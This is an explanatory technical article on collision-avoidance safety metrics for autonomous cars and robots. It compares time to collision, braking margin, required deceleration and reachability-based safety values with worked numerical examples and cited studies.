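# Approximate and precise safety metrics for collision avoidance by autonomous agents

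## What a safety metric measures and what an agent can know

A safety metric is a number that a car, aircraft or robot computes at each moment to indicate how dangerous its situation is. Engineers use these numbers to warn drivers, start emergency braking, train robots and grade automated vehicles after a test. In road traffic, the idea goes back to around 1970, when researchers began to study dangerous encounters as well as accidents (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, 2022). Most metrics in use are estimates. A few determine exactly whether any available action can still avoid a collision, but they need a complete description of the scene and a model of how everything in it can move.

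Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and its software proposes a new combination of steering and throttle or brake ten times a second. The car covers a metre between proposals. A separate component, called a safety filter, has that tenth of a second to let the action through or replace it with a safer one. The fallback behaviour it switches to, such as full braking, is called a backup policy. Real robots run at this pace. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that uses only colour-camera images and works in steps of a tenth of a second. In a test, the experimenters commanded a mobile robot to drive straight ahead through a library and a lobby, whatever stood in the way. The filter overrode the command, slowing for a person who crossed and steering away from a static obstacle.

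### State, observation and distance

The state of a scene is the information needed to predict its motion, namely the positions, speeds and headings of the agent and all relevant objects. An agent gets only an observation of the state from its cameras, radar and laser scanners. This observation is usually incomplete and contains errors. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) writes the observation as *o = ζ(e, x)*, where *e* is the environment and *x* is the robot's own state. The observation depends on the robot's state because sensors have a limited range and field of view, and objects block each other. For example, a car may have to move two metres forward before its sensors can detect the gap between two parked vans.

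A collision is contact between the agent's body and something else. Software usually checks for it with simplified shapes, and the choice of shape affects the result. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers each car with three circles and counts a collision when circles of two cars overlap. A single circle around a car five metres long and two metres wide would stick out a metre and a half on either side, so the check could count a collision when two cars pass each other in neighbouring lanes without touching.

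Signed distance is the distance to the nearest obstacle surface, with a minus sign inside the obstacle. Planned paths sometimes cut through obstacles, and the planning software can then use the negative values to find a direction in which to push the path out. For an agent with a body, the metric is the smallest signed distance over all points of its outline.

Signed distance is a crude safety metric. Yan and colleagues write any safety metric as a function *y = F(s)* from information about the scene to a number, and an alarm starts when *y* crosses a threshold. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until contact if every speed and heading stays the same. Smaller values mean more danger, and a common threshold is 1.5 seconds. For other metrics, larger values mean more danger. One that Yan and colleagues tested is the strongest acceleration the car would need to escape, and they set its alarm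 at 8 m/s², roughly the limit of a car's brakes.

### From safe to unavoidable

Suppose that a stationary obstacle is in the lane of the car from the example, and that the car's brakes can slow it by 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 100/16, or 6.25 metres. At a distance of 60 metres the car is safe, and ordinary driving will deal with the obstacle. At 12 metres the car is in danger but can still avoid the collision if full braking starts within about half a second. At 5 metres braking can no longer prevent the crash, even though the signed distance is still well above zero.

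If steering cannot prevent it either, the agent cannot avoid the collision. The paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced this idea to robotics, with a definition that accounts for the motion of both the robot and the obstacles. A textbook passage, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall. The passage explains that the region from which a crash is certain hardly extends beyond the obstacle at low speed but grows dramatically as speed rises. For the braking car, doubling the speed to 20 m/s extends that region from 6.25 metres to 25.

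Given a model, physics determines which collisions are avoidable, but the line between safe and dangerous is more a matter of convention. Yan and colleagues leave near misses out of their evaluation because they see no objective way to identify them. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no standard definition of a critical object.

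An alarm can prevent a crash only if it comes while the collision is still avoidable, though a later alarm can still make the crash less severe. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, according to the notice opening an investigation by the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo, as quoted in Education Week (2026), said the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the braking removed roughly seven eighths of it. Waymo reported minor injuries. Neither account establishes whether the car could still have avoided the child when she appeared.

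### Two sources of approximation

A precise metric uses the full state and a stated motion model to determine whether a collision can still be avoided. An approximate metric estimates danger from less information, and it can fall short in two ways.

An agent may lack information. The car in Santa Monica could not have calculated with the child's position before she stepped out, because it could not observe her. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a paper on planning with limited visibility, lists two earlier Waymo collisions of this type in San Francisco, one with a car behind a city bus and one with a cyclist behind a delivery truck. *OnCue* (2026) tests driving software in simulation against road users who emerge from hiding, and shows how much the outcome depends on the time that remains once they appear. One planner hit the pedestrian in all 16 tests that gave it half a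 second after the pedestrian came into view. With 1.5 seconds or more, it collided in at most 20% of tests. Sixteen tests are few, but the trend is what one would expect from stopping distances.

One part of a machine can also lack information that another part has. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) presents a robot whose navigation map omits obstacles in the camera blind spots along its sides. The robot therefore has an added safety filter that works directly on the points from its laser scanner.

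The other shortfall is simplified motion, which can mislead an agent even when its sensors work perfectly. Suppose a pedestrian is walking along the pavement, parallel to the road. The car tracks her position and speed without error, extends her path in a straight line and predicts no collision. Then she turns and steps off the kerb. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) calls this dependence on preset motion assumptions the main limitation of TTC and its relatives. Gamerdinger and colleagues replace the straight line with a rounded zone covering the places a pedestrian might reach at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s. Over two seconds that zone extends more than five metres, far enough to cover a traffic lane, so the method also treats people who have no intention of crossing as collision risks.

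Designers accept simplified motion largely because exact solutions take too long to compute. According to Derajić, one exact solution takes seconds to minutes, even for robots with only a few state variables, while the filter in the example has a tenth of a second. Many systems both simplify motion and work from limited information. The filter in *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots among moving obstacles, tests each candidate action against only the obstacles it currently observes, and predicts their motion a short way ahead from their tracked velocities.

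The two shortfalls need different remedies. A faster computer or a better model of walking helps with the pedestrian who turns, but neither reveals the child behind the SUV. For the child, the remedies are another viewpoint, a lower speed, or a plan that allows for someone being there. In Derajić's formal treatment, safety in a partly seen world rests on the assumption that anything the sensors have not yet revealed is far enough away for the robot to avoid it once it appears. Whether this assumption holds depends on the robot's sensors and speed, so a better metric cannot make it true.

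### Precise relative to what?

Even a precise metric is precise only relative to its model. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that places objects in the path of driving software, marks a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path prevents it within four seconds. The rule ignores steering. It marks the collision as unavoidable for the car five metres from its obstacle, but if the obstacle juts only half a metre into the car's path, a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² would shift the car by a metre in the remaining half second, which in theory is enough to get past.

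Yan and colleagues let the car brake and steer within the limits of tyre grip, and assume that the other vehicles follow the paths they actually took. *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets a much harder test, in which the car counts as safe only if it can stay clear however the others behave. A car in the next lane that could swerve but almost certainly will not is a threat only under the second model. The safety value is the smallest signed distance the agent will reach if it acts as well as it can from now on, and it also depends on how the other vehicles are modelled.

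A claim that a robot "cannot collide" is incomplete without its assumptions. Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, argues that nobody can guarantee absolute safety for robots that share space with people, and that designers should state which weaker level of safety they achieve.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a car meets other road users 1,000 times, and an examiner with complete records later finds that 20 of these encounters were dangerous. The counts below are invented.

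| | Alarm in time | No alarm in time |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (20) | 16 | 4 misses |
| Harmless (980) | 24 false alarms | 956 |

A miss is a dangerous situation in which the metric gave no alarm in time, so an alarm given once the collision is unavoidable counts as a miss. A false alarm is an unnecessary warning or intervention. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Because danger is rare, most alarms were false even though only 24 of the 980 harmless encounters set one off. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. It is 97.2% in the table, but a metric that never gave an alarm would score 98%.

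Precision and recall can differ greatly. When Gamerdinger and colleagues applied TTC to pedestrians in simulated traffic, it reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.03. Almost all its alarms were correct, but it missed nearly all the pedestrians labelled critical. Both figures also depend on who counts as endangered. Yan and colleagues count every alarm on a trip without a collision as false, even one just before a near miss. In records of real driving, an alarm can also make the driver brake and so prevent the crash that would have shown it was correct.

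Lead time is the time between an alarm and the collision or near-collision it warns of. For the car at 10 m/s, braking can no longer prevent a collision once impact is 0.625 seconds away. An alarm with half a second of lead time is too late, and one with 1.5 seconds leaves less than 0.9 seconds to react. *ReactBench-AD* shows a similar limit. Collisions that braking could not prevent occurred only where the object lay half a second ahead. They made up 22% of these half-second samples in one test set and 28% in the other.

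### What the number is for

How much a miss or a false alarm matters depends on how the metric is used. The hardest use is triggering an intervention during operation, because the metric must be computed from the agent's own perception before the next action. An alarm also prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to intervene, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Yan and colleagues rank recall above precision for this use, since any miss may end in a crash. False alarms can also do harm, depending on the intervention. Braking hard on a motorway for no reason is dangerous. The filter on the guide dog changes only those parts of a velocity command that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle, so a false alarm causes little more than a small detour.

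Training and planning use a metric to guide a search for better behaviour. *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2022) defines collision risk as the fraction of possible manoeuvres that end in a collision, and uses it to make practice encounters harder. The paper aims to train an agent that avoids obstacles better, and explicitly leaves finding the best possible risk metric out of scope. This is reasonable because the search depends mostly on how the metric ranks situations, and the ranking would stay the same if every value were a third too high. Errors in the ranking do more harm, because a planner that minimises the metric will tend towards whatever the metric wrongly rates as safe. The effect of an error also depends on whether the planner uses the metric as a cost or as a constraint. Derajić notes that an inaccurate cost may only make a robot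 less efficient, whereas an inaccurate constraint can make an unsafe motion appear feasible.

Judging a system afterwards is the easiest task, because the evaluator has recordings of what everyone did and doesn't need to predict or hurry. Post-encroachment time, for example, is the interval between one road user leaving a patch of road and the next one entering it. As Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, it can be known only after the encounter is over, so it can help to compare junctions but cannot warn anyone in that encounter. Judging a finished drive also calls for different thresholds than acting during one. *AgentDrive* (2026) grades simulated drives by their lowest TTC, with limits of 0.5 seconds for unsafe and 1.0 second for a near miss. The 0.5-second limit is serviceable for labelling a finished drive, but it would be useless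 as a trigger for the car in the example, since braking stops being enough at 0.625 seconds.

Yan and colleagues put precision first in road tests that grade a vehicle, because a false alarm counts a nonexistent danger against the vehicle. Engineers who search large recordings for dangerous scenes would rather accept false alarms than miss a dangerous scene. Westhofen and colleagues suggest that a first pass may deliberately flag too much, because a later check can discard harmless scenes but can't recover dangerous ones that the first pass missed.

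## The precise question: can a collision still be avoided?

For a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, one formula determines whether braking can still prevent the collision. The same reasoning applies to steering and moving road users, but it requires far more computation.

### The braking margin

Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the car's speed, *ρ* the reaction delay before the brakes act, and *a* the strongest deceleration the brakes can deliver. During the delay the car keeps its speed and covers a distance of *vρ*. Its speed then falls evenly to zero, which takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v/2*, so the car covers another *v²/(2a)*. Subtracting both from the distance gives the braking margin:

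*m = d − (vρ + v²/(2a))*

The car can stop with *m* metres to spare if *m* is positive, and hits the obstacle even under full braking if *m* is negative. The car from the earlier example drives at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². It travels one metre during a reaction delay of 0.1 seconds and another 6.25 metres while braking, so its margin at 12 metres from the obstacle is 4.75 metres. A human driver who takes one second to react needs 16.25 metres to stop, so the margin there is −4.25 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking to 4 m/s², the automated car's margin drops to −1.5 metres.

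The formula covers braking only, and at higher speeds steering may work when braking no longer does. Moving two metres sideways at 8 m/s² takes about 0.7 seconds at any speed. At 10 m/s the car travels seven metres in that time, so braking is the better choice. At 20 m/s it travels 14 metres, whereas stopping takes 25. When an obstacle is between 14 and 25 metres away, the braking margin is negative, but the car can still swerve clear if there is free space beside the obstacle. A precise metric therefore has to compare all the actions open to the agent.

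### The safety value and its recursion

The safety value *V* is the smallest signed distance from now on under the agent's best actions, so its sign shows whether a collision can still be avoided. Derajić gives *V* in closed form for a vehicle that can only brake or accelerate in front of a wall. While the vehicle approaches, *V* is the distance minus *v²/(2a)*, which is the braking margin without a reaction delay. If the vehicle is standing still or moving away, *V* is the current distance. If *V* is negative, its magnitude is how far the vehicle would go into the wall if the wall offered no resistance.

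Most situations have no such formula, but *V* can be computed step by step. The smallest distance from now on is either the current distance or the smallest distance from the next moment on, whichever is less. The agent picks the action that makes the second of these as large as possible. A cautious model then assumes that the other road users do whatever makes it as small as possible:

*V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′) }*

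Here *x* is the state, *l(x)* the signed distance, *u* the agent's action, *w* the actions of everyone else, and *x′* the state one step later. Because the minimum over *w* is inside the maximum over *u*, the others choose *w* already knowing *u*.

In this example, the car is 7 metres from a wall, travelling at 10 m/s, and we compare two actions for the next tenth of a second. There are no other road users, so we can omit the inner minimum.

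- **Full braking** brings the car to 6.04 metres from the wall at 9.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 5.29 metres, so the value of the next state is 0.75 metres.
- **Holding speed** brings it to 6 metres at 10 m/s. Stopping takes 6.25 metres, so the value is −0.25 metres.

The better action gives 0.75 metres, which is less than the current distance of 7 metres, so *V* is 0.75 metres. The calculation also identifies braking now as the action to take, because the car then stops 75 centimetres short of the wall. If the car continues at constant speed for another tenth of a second, it will be too late to brake. A safety filter with these values would therefore reject continuing at constant speed.

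This example used the closed form for the value of the next state. Without a closed form, a computer can set *V* equal to the signed distance in every state and then apply the recursion repeatedly. Each pass extends the look-ahead by one step. For the car at 10 m/s and 5 metres from the wall, *V* starts at 5 metres and stays positive for six passes, because the impact is almost 0.7 seconds away even under full braking. A computation that stopped there would class the state as safe, although the collision is unavoidable. *V* turns negative in the seventh pass and settles near −1.25 metres after about 13, when the look-ahead covers the whole braking manoeuvre.

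The starting point also matters because the recursion has useless solutions. If every state has the same value, lower than any signed distance in the scene, the equation holds everywhere but the values carry no information. Derajić found that neural networks trained on the corresponding equation alone often learned such solutions.

In continuous time, the method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation is a differential equation for how the value changes over time, and "reachability" refers to the states from which the agent can end up in a collision. The standard solver stores *V* on a grid of states and works backwards in time. At each grid point, it estimates the slope of *V* from the neighbouring points, finds the best action and updates the value. As in the recursion, it then keeps the smaller of this value and the signed distance. In the solution, the sign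 of *V* separates avoidable from unavoidable collisions, its size gives the margin, and its slope shows which way to evade.

### Why distance is an optimistic bound

The current signed distance is an upper bound on *V*, because "from now on" includes the present moment. If the car is 12 metres from the wall now, its smallest distance from now on cannot be more than 12 metres. Zero distance means a collision, but the car may be unable to avoid one even from 12 metres away. The table shows the car 12 metres from the wall at different speeds, again without a reaction delay.

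| Speed towards the wall | Signed distance | Distance needed to stop | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 12 m | 0 m | 12 m |
| 5 m/s | 12 m | 1.6 m | 10.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 12 m | 6.3 m | 5.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 12 m | 14.1 m | −2.1 m |
| 20 m/s | 12 m | 25 m | −13 m |

The dynamics make the safety value lower than the distance to the obstacle. In this example, the difference equals the braking distance, wherever the wall stands. In general, it also depends on how tightly the agent can turn, which way it is heading and how the obstacles move, so a robot may be far from a moving obstacle and still be unable to avoid it.

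Derajić uses this relationship to make learned approximations of the safety value more robust. His neural networks estimate only the gap between the safety value and the directly computed distance, and this estimate cannot be negative. The software subtracts it from the distance, so no matter how bad the estimate is, the result never classifies a position inside a known obstacle as safe.

### What the computation costs

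The recursion needs the value of the next state, which could be almost anywhere, so the standard solver computes *V* for the whole grid. A car on a flat road has at least four state variables: two coordinates, a heading and a speed. With 100 grid points per variable, four variables require 10⁸ points and six require 10¹². At eight bytes per value, storage grows from 0.8 gigabytes to 8 terabytes. The solver also has to find the best action at every point in every pass.

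Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables. Even below that limit, the grid may have to be coarse. One of his five-variable problems used only seven grid points each for heading and speed. If seven headings cover a full circle, they are more than 50 degrees apart.

A solution is also valid only for one arrangement of obstacles. When a robot discovers a box behind a shelf, the signed distance changes and the computation has to start again. If the obstacles move along predicted paths, time becomes another variable. For these reasons, engineers normally compute exact safety values before deployment, and the filter uses something derived from them.

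Derajić's dissertation reduces the computation in several ways. One is to describe a robot and a single moving obstacle by their relative position and motion. The problem then has four variables, no longer depends on time, and takes seconds to solve. A neural network learns the solution once, and the robot evaluates the network for every nearby pedestrian and combines the results, with the most dangerous pedestrian dominating. The combined result can be too optimistic even when the value for each pair is exact, because the robot may be able to avoid one pedestrian by going left and another by going right, but be unable to avoid both together.

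Another of Derajić's methods does not need a grid. It computes values for scattered sample states by searching over sequences of actions, and a neural network trained on these values estimates the values for other states. In many robot models, the commands enter the equations of motion linearly, so the best action at any instant can always be found among the extremes, such as full braking combined with full steering to one side. A vehicle with two commands has four such combinations. Over 20 steps, these give 4²⁰, or about 10¹², sequences, so for larger problems the search keeps only a limited number of promising sequences at each step. Derajić applied this method to systems with up to 13 state variables, for which a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁶ points.

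This search can underestimate the value by discarding the only sequence that would have avoided a collision, or overestimate it by ending too early and missing a later collision. Derajić derives no bound on the total error and checks the learned values in simulation.

*Geometry-Evolving Barrier Functions for Safety Evaluation in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Belardinelli and Abate, 2026) reduces computation by calculating *V* along one trajectory at a time instead of over the whole state space. The method starts with a rough trajectory for the agent and works backwards from its end, tracking the value, slope and curvature of *V*. It uses the slope to find better actions, which produce a new trajectory, and then repeats the procedure. In the paper's experiments, the trajectory changed little after about 20 rounds.

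For two cars, whose eight state variables reduce to five in relative coordinates, a standard grid solver took 48 minutes and the new method took 0.38 seconds. The new method also solved an eight-variable problem in 1.09 seconds. That problem cannot be reduced in this way, and the grid solver could not solve it. The new method's times are still several times longer than the tenth of a second available to the filter in the example.

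The comparison also favours the new method, because the grid solver computes values for all states and the new method only for those near one trajectory. The new method assumes that the obstacle moves in a known way and does not try to cause a collision, and nobody has proved that its repeated updates always converge. More seriously, its equation leaves out the minimum with the current distance, so it rates a trajectory by the distance at the end of the time window. A car that drove through an obstacle and came out on the other side could therefore score well. Zhang and colleagues' reference solutions leave out the same minimum, so close agreement with them does not show that the method would detect such a collision.

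Their accuracy figures also need careful reading. In the five-variable test, the average error stayed below 0.15, but all 20 sampled states had values above 13, far from the zero that separates safe from unsafe. In a smaller problem, for a state close to that boundary, the method gave −0.0015 where the grid solver gave about 0.035. It erred on the side of caution by classing a barely safe state as unsafe.

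### Two assumptions about other road users

The recursion does not specify which actions *w* the others can take. A constant-velocity model only lets them keep the same speed and direction, while a worst-case model allows everything they are physically able to do. Allowing more actions cannot raise the minimum, so the worst-case safety value is never higher than the constant-velocity one, as long as keeping the same speed and direction is still allowed. Two metrics for automated driving illustrate the practical effects of these assumptions.

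The PEGASUS Criticality Metric, named after the research project that produced it, assumes constant velocity. It predicts where the surrounding vehicles will be and plans the least demanding trajectory that stays clear of them. The online catalogue Criticality Metrics lists it as the *Trajectory Criticality Index (TCI)* and gives the cost that the planner minimises. The cost is a weighted sum over the look-ahead period with four parts:

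- a penalty for coming closer to the vehicle ahead than a two-second gap
- a penalty for straying sideways from the position farthest from all obstacles, which increases with speed
- the square of the braking or forward acceleration, relative to the available tyre grip
- the square of the sideways acceleration, also relative to the grip

The last two parts of the cost are measured relative to grip, so the same braking adds nine times as much to them on a surface with a third of the grip. Braking and steering also share the grip, so a car that brakes at the limit cannot steer at the same time. Yan and colleagues explain that the metric can be either the total cost or the strongest acceleration in the planned manoeuvre, which they use in their tests.

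Only the car has choices, so this is an ordinary minimisation, which computers can solve quickly. The result measures how hard it is to escape, which is useful well before a collision becomes unavoidable, while *V* is still comfortably positive. However, the result depends on the chosen weights and has no fixed value at which a collision becomes unavoidable. The metric also ignores vehicles behind the car.

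The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM) assumes the worst case, in which another road user tries to get as close as possible to the car while the car tries to get away. *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* describes an optimisation that computes how far apart the two would be after 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds, and so on up to one second, if each pursued its aim as well as it could. The first time at which the distance is two metres or less is the metric's version of time to collision. The calculation repeats this for every nearby road user and reports the smallest result.

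Treating road users one at a time means assuming that at most one of them behaves aggressively and the rest cooperate. Without this assumption, a car surrounded by four others would almost always be in danger. In the paper's tests of 2,079 variations of this boxed-in situation under the assumption, the metric rated 571 as unsafe. It never rated the car unsafe when the car matched its neighbours' speed and heading at 25 m/s, presumably because the car could then copy any manoeuvre an identical car might make.

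MPrISM is fast because it assumes small changes in heading and speed, which makes the equations of motion linear. With eight parallel processes and five other road users, it handled more than 20 scenes per second, so it would fit into the tenth of a second in the example.

Although MPrISM makes pessimistic assumptions about other drivers, it can rate a situation as safer than the safety value does. One reason is its short look-ahead. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 20 metres from a lorry that blocks the entire road. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it will crash. But under full braking it covers only 16 metres in the first second, so a metric that looks one second ahead finds no collision. The two-metre limit delays detection further if the metric measures the distance between the vehicles' centres, because two five-metre cars in line already touch when their centres are five metres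 apart. Another reason is that the optimisation sets the other road user's entire sequence of actions before the car responds, which gives the car foresight that it lacks in the recursion.

### Exact for the model, too pessimistic for the road

Even without these simplifications, a worst-case value can overstate danger. Suppose a car is overtaking a long lorry on a motorway, with the lorry 1.5 metres away on one side and a crash barrier right beside the car on the other. If the lorry swerved towards the car with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², it would close the gap in one second. In that time, full braking would move the car back only four metres relative to the lorry, when it needs about ten to get clear. The worst-case safety value is therefore negative, which is correct for the model because the lorry can force a collision that the car cannot prevent. Yet cars pass lorries like this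 all the time, and hardly any crash.

The overstatement comes from the minimum over the others' actions. It depends only on which actions are possible, so a swerve that one driver in a million might make counts as much as staying in lane. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes a case of one car following another in which MPrISM gave a low predicted time to collision, but no collision occurred. The calculation may still be correct, since the value describes what could have happened if the car in front had taken the worst possible action. But a driver who got an alarm each time would soon ignore it.

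A robot that acts on such worst-case values may find no permissible way through a dense crowd, because somebody could always step into its path. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Assuming narrower limits on how people can move makes the problem less severe but weakens the guarantee. Some of the failures in Derajić's simulations involved pedestrians who turned more sharply than his model allowed.

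A constant-velocity model avoids freezing as long as the predicted paths leave a gap, but it may predict a collision with a pedestrian who is about to stop at the kerb, or fail to predict one with a car that is about to cut in. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a collision was already unavoidable, but the PEGASUS metric gave no alarm because it assumed the other car would keep its heading, which left an apparent escape route.

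A model could also weight the other agents' actions by how likely they are, which the MPrISM paper mentions as a possible extension. The lorry's rare swerve would then barely affect the result, but the result would estimate risk and could no longer establish whether the collision can be avoided.

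## Distance, time to collision and braking margin

The most common safety metrics need little more than the gap to the vehicle ahead and the speeds of both vehicles. A car in traffic can measure these many times a second, but it has no time to compute safety values on a grid. In the table, *d* is the gap between the car's front and the rear of the vehicle ahead, *v* is the car's speed, and *Δv* is the closing speed (*v* minus the speed of the vehicle ahead).

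| Metric | Formula | Inputs | Hidden assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | *d* | Gap | Speed does not matter |
| Time headway | *d/v* | Gap, own speed | The other vehicle's speed does not matter |
| TTC | *d/Δv*, or infinite if the gap is not shrinking | Gap, both speeds | Nobody brakes, accelerates or turns |
| Required deceleration | *Δv²/(2d)* | Gap, both speeds | The other vehicle keeps its speed, and the brakes act at once |
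| Two-dimensional TTC | The smaller of a lengthwise and a sideways TTC | Gaps and speeds in both directions, vehicle sizes | Both vehicles keep their speed and point the same way |

Time headway is the time the car needs to reach the spot where the vehicle ahead is now. Authorities in several countries use it to advise drivers on following distances and as a threshold for fines, according to Westhofen and colleagues. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), international rules for cars that stay in their lane on motorways without the driver's help, also uses it to set the following distance. The minimum gap is the car's speed multiplied by a time that rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, the highest speed the original version allowed. At 60 km/h, the minimum gap is 26.7 metres.

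Headway does not depend on the speed of the vehicle ahead. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind another, has a headway of two seconds whether the other car is also doing 30 m/s or is stopped in a traffic jam. If the other car is stopped, braking at 8 m/s² takes 56 metres, which leaves an eighth of a second to react.

Time to collision (TTC) includes the other vehicle's speed. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed it as the unit of a scale that would let observers identify near misses objectively. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, describe how Hayward plotted TTC during an encounter. The value falls as the vehicles approach and rises again after somebody brakes or swerves. Its minimum indicates how close they came to a crash. A car that uses TTC to trigger braking or swerving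 has to act while the value is still falling.

Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact. If the vehicle ahead is also braking, the usual formula adds its deceleration, which can overstate the danger. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is 50 metres behind one at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives 8 + 400/100, or 12 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. But the car ahead stops after 6.25 metres, so the follower has 56.25 metres to stop in, and braking at 8 m/s² is just enough. The error arises because the formula treats the car ahead as still decelerating after it has stopped, which would mean it was driving backwards.

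### Two cars and a wall

Suppose two cars are driving towards a wall, and both can brake at 8 m/s² without delay. Car A is 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. Car B is 8 metres away at 10 m/s.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 20 m | 8 m |
| TTC | 1.0 s | 0.8 s |
| Distance needed to stop | 25 m | 6.25 m |
| Braking margin | −5 m | 1.75 m |
| Required deceleration | 10 m/s² | 6.25 m/s² |

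Distance and TTC both rank B as more dangerous, but B can stop in time, while A will hit the wall at about 9 m/s even under full braking. Lowering the TTC threshold does not help. A threshold of 0.7 seconds would not flag B yet, but it would also not flag A until A was 14 metres from the wall. The ranking fails because doubling the speed halves the TTC at a given distance but quadruples the distance needed to stop.

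Braking margin and required deceleration give the right result for both cars because they compare the situation with what the brakes can do. If braking starts without delay, the two metrics always give the same answer about whether it can still prevent the collision. They can still differ on which of two situations is more dangerous. A car 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s has a margin of 15 metres and needs to brake at 5 m/s², whereas a car 3 metres away at 5 m/s has a margin of 1.4 metres and needs 4.2 m/s². The faster car is in more danger according to required deceleration, but the slower car is according to braking margin. The margin is the more useful warning for a robot whose distance measurements may be off by a metre. Required deceleration is more useful on a road that may be slippery, because it shows how much grip the stop would need.

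B has little room for error by either measure. At 10 m/s it would cover its 1.75-metre margin in 0.175 seconds, so it would crash if the delay before the brakes act grew by more than that.

### No single TTC threshold fits all speeds

At constant speed, a car covers its stopping distance of *v²/(2a)* in *v/(2a)* seconds. This is the critical TTC, below which braking can no longer prevent the collision. A reaction delay adds its full length to the critical TTC. When the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, the same formula applies with the closing speed in place of *v*. The table compares the critical TTC for 8 m/s² with the common threshold of 1.5 seconds.

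| Closing speed | Critical TTC | Distance when TTC is 1.5 s | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.31 s | 7.5 m | 1.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.63 s | 15 m | 6.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 1.25 s | 30 m | 25 m |
| 24 m/s | 1.5 s | 36 m | 36 m |
| 30 m/s | 1.88 s | 45 m | 56.3 m |

At 5 m/s the alarm starts when the car still has almost five times the distance it needs to stop, so false alarms would be constant in a car park. At 30 m/s the alarm starts 11 metres too late.

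Traffic researchers met this problem in practice, as Davis and colleagues recount. Users of a Swedish method for studying dangerous encounters initially counted an encounter at an urban junction as serious if the TTC was below 1.5 seconds when somebody began to brake or swerve. At rural junctions, researchers found that they also had to consider speed. They eventually graded encounters by TTC divided by closing speed, where a lower value means more danger. This ratio equals 1 divided by twice the required deceleration. It is 0.05 for car A and 0.08 for car B, so it correctly ranks A as more dangerous. American researchers working on collision warnings arrived at much the same measure, with a required deceleration of 0.65 *g* (about 6.4 m/s²) as a rough boundary between crashes and near-crashes.

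A TTC rule can also work if the threshold rises with closing speed, as in Regulation 157's rule for cars that cut in ahead of the automated one. The automated car must avoid a collision if the TTC is above the threshold when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, provided the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) describes this rule in terms of a model driver who brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds. The critical TTC in seconds is then 0.35 + *Δv*/12, where *Δv* is the closing speed in m/s. This gives about 0.8 seconds at 5 m/s and 1.6 seconds at 15 m/s.

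The same regulation contains another model driver, meant to be careful and competent, who reacts when the TTC falls to a fixed threshold of 2 seconds. This driver starts braking 0.6 seconds later and takes another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.59 m/s². A steady build-up adds about as much stopping distance as a delay half as long, so the driver has the equivalent of 1.1 seconds left for full braking, enough for closing speeds up to about 60 km/h. A fixed threshold could therefore work under the original regulation, which had a top speed of 60 km/h, but this driver would crash at higher closing speeds.

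A car that waits to brake until braking is just sufficient to prevent a collision will drive uncomfortably and have many close calls. de Gelder and Op den Camp simulated both model drivers in scenarios from recordings of German motorways, with initial headways between 2 and 0.2 seconds. Both frequently let the TTC fall below one second or exceeded 80% on a scale where 100% means that braking can no longer prevent the collision. This happened much more often with the driver that used the speed-dependent threshold. Such a threshold may still be a fair legal test of which collisions a system should have prevented.

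### Contact from the side

Suppose a car and a lorry are driving side by side at 25 m/s, one metre apart, and the lorry drifts towards the car at 0.5 m/s. They will touch in two seconds, but ordinary time to collision (TTC) is infinite because neither vehicle is gaining on the other.

Two-dimensional TTC divides the gap between the vehicles by their closing speed, once lengthwise and once sideways. Each result counts only if the vehicles will also overlap in the other direction at that moment, since otherwise they would pass without colliding. The metric is the smaller of the results that count, here two seconds.

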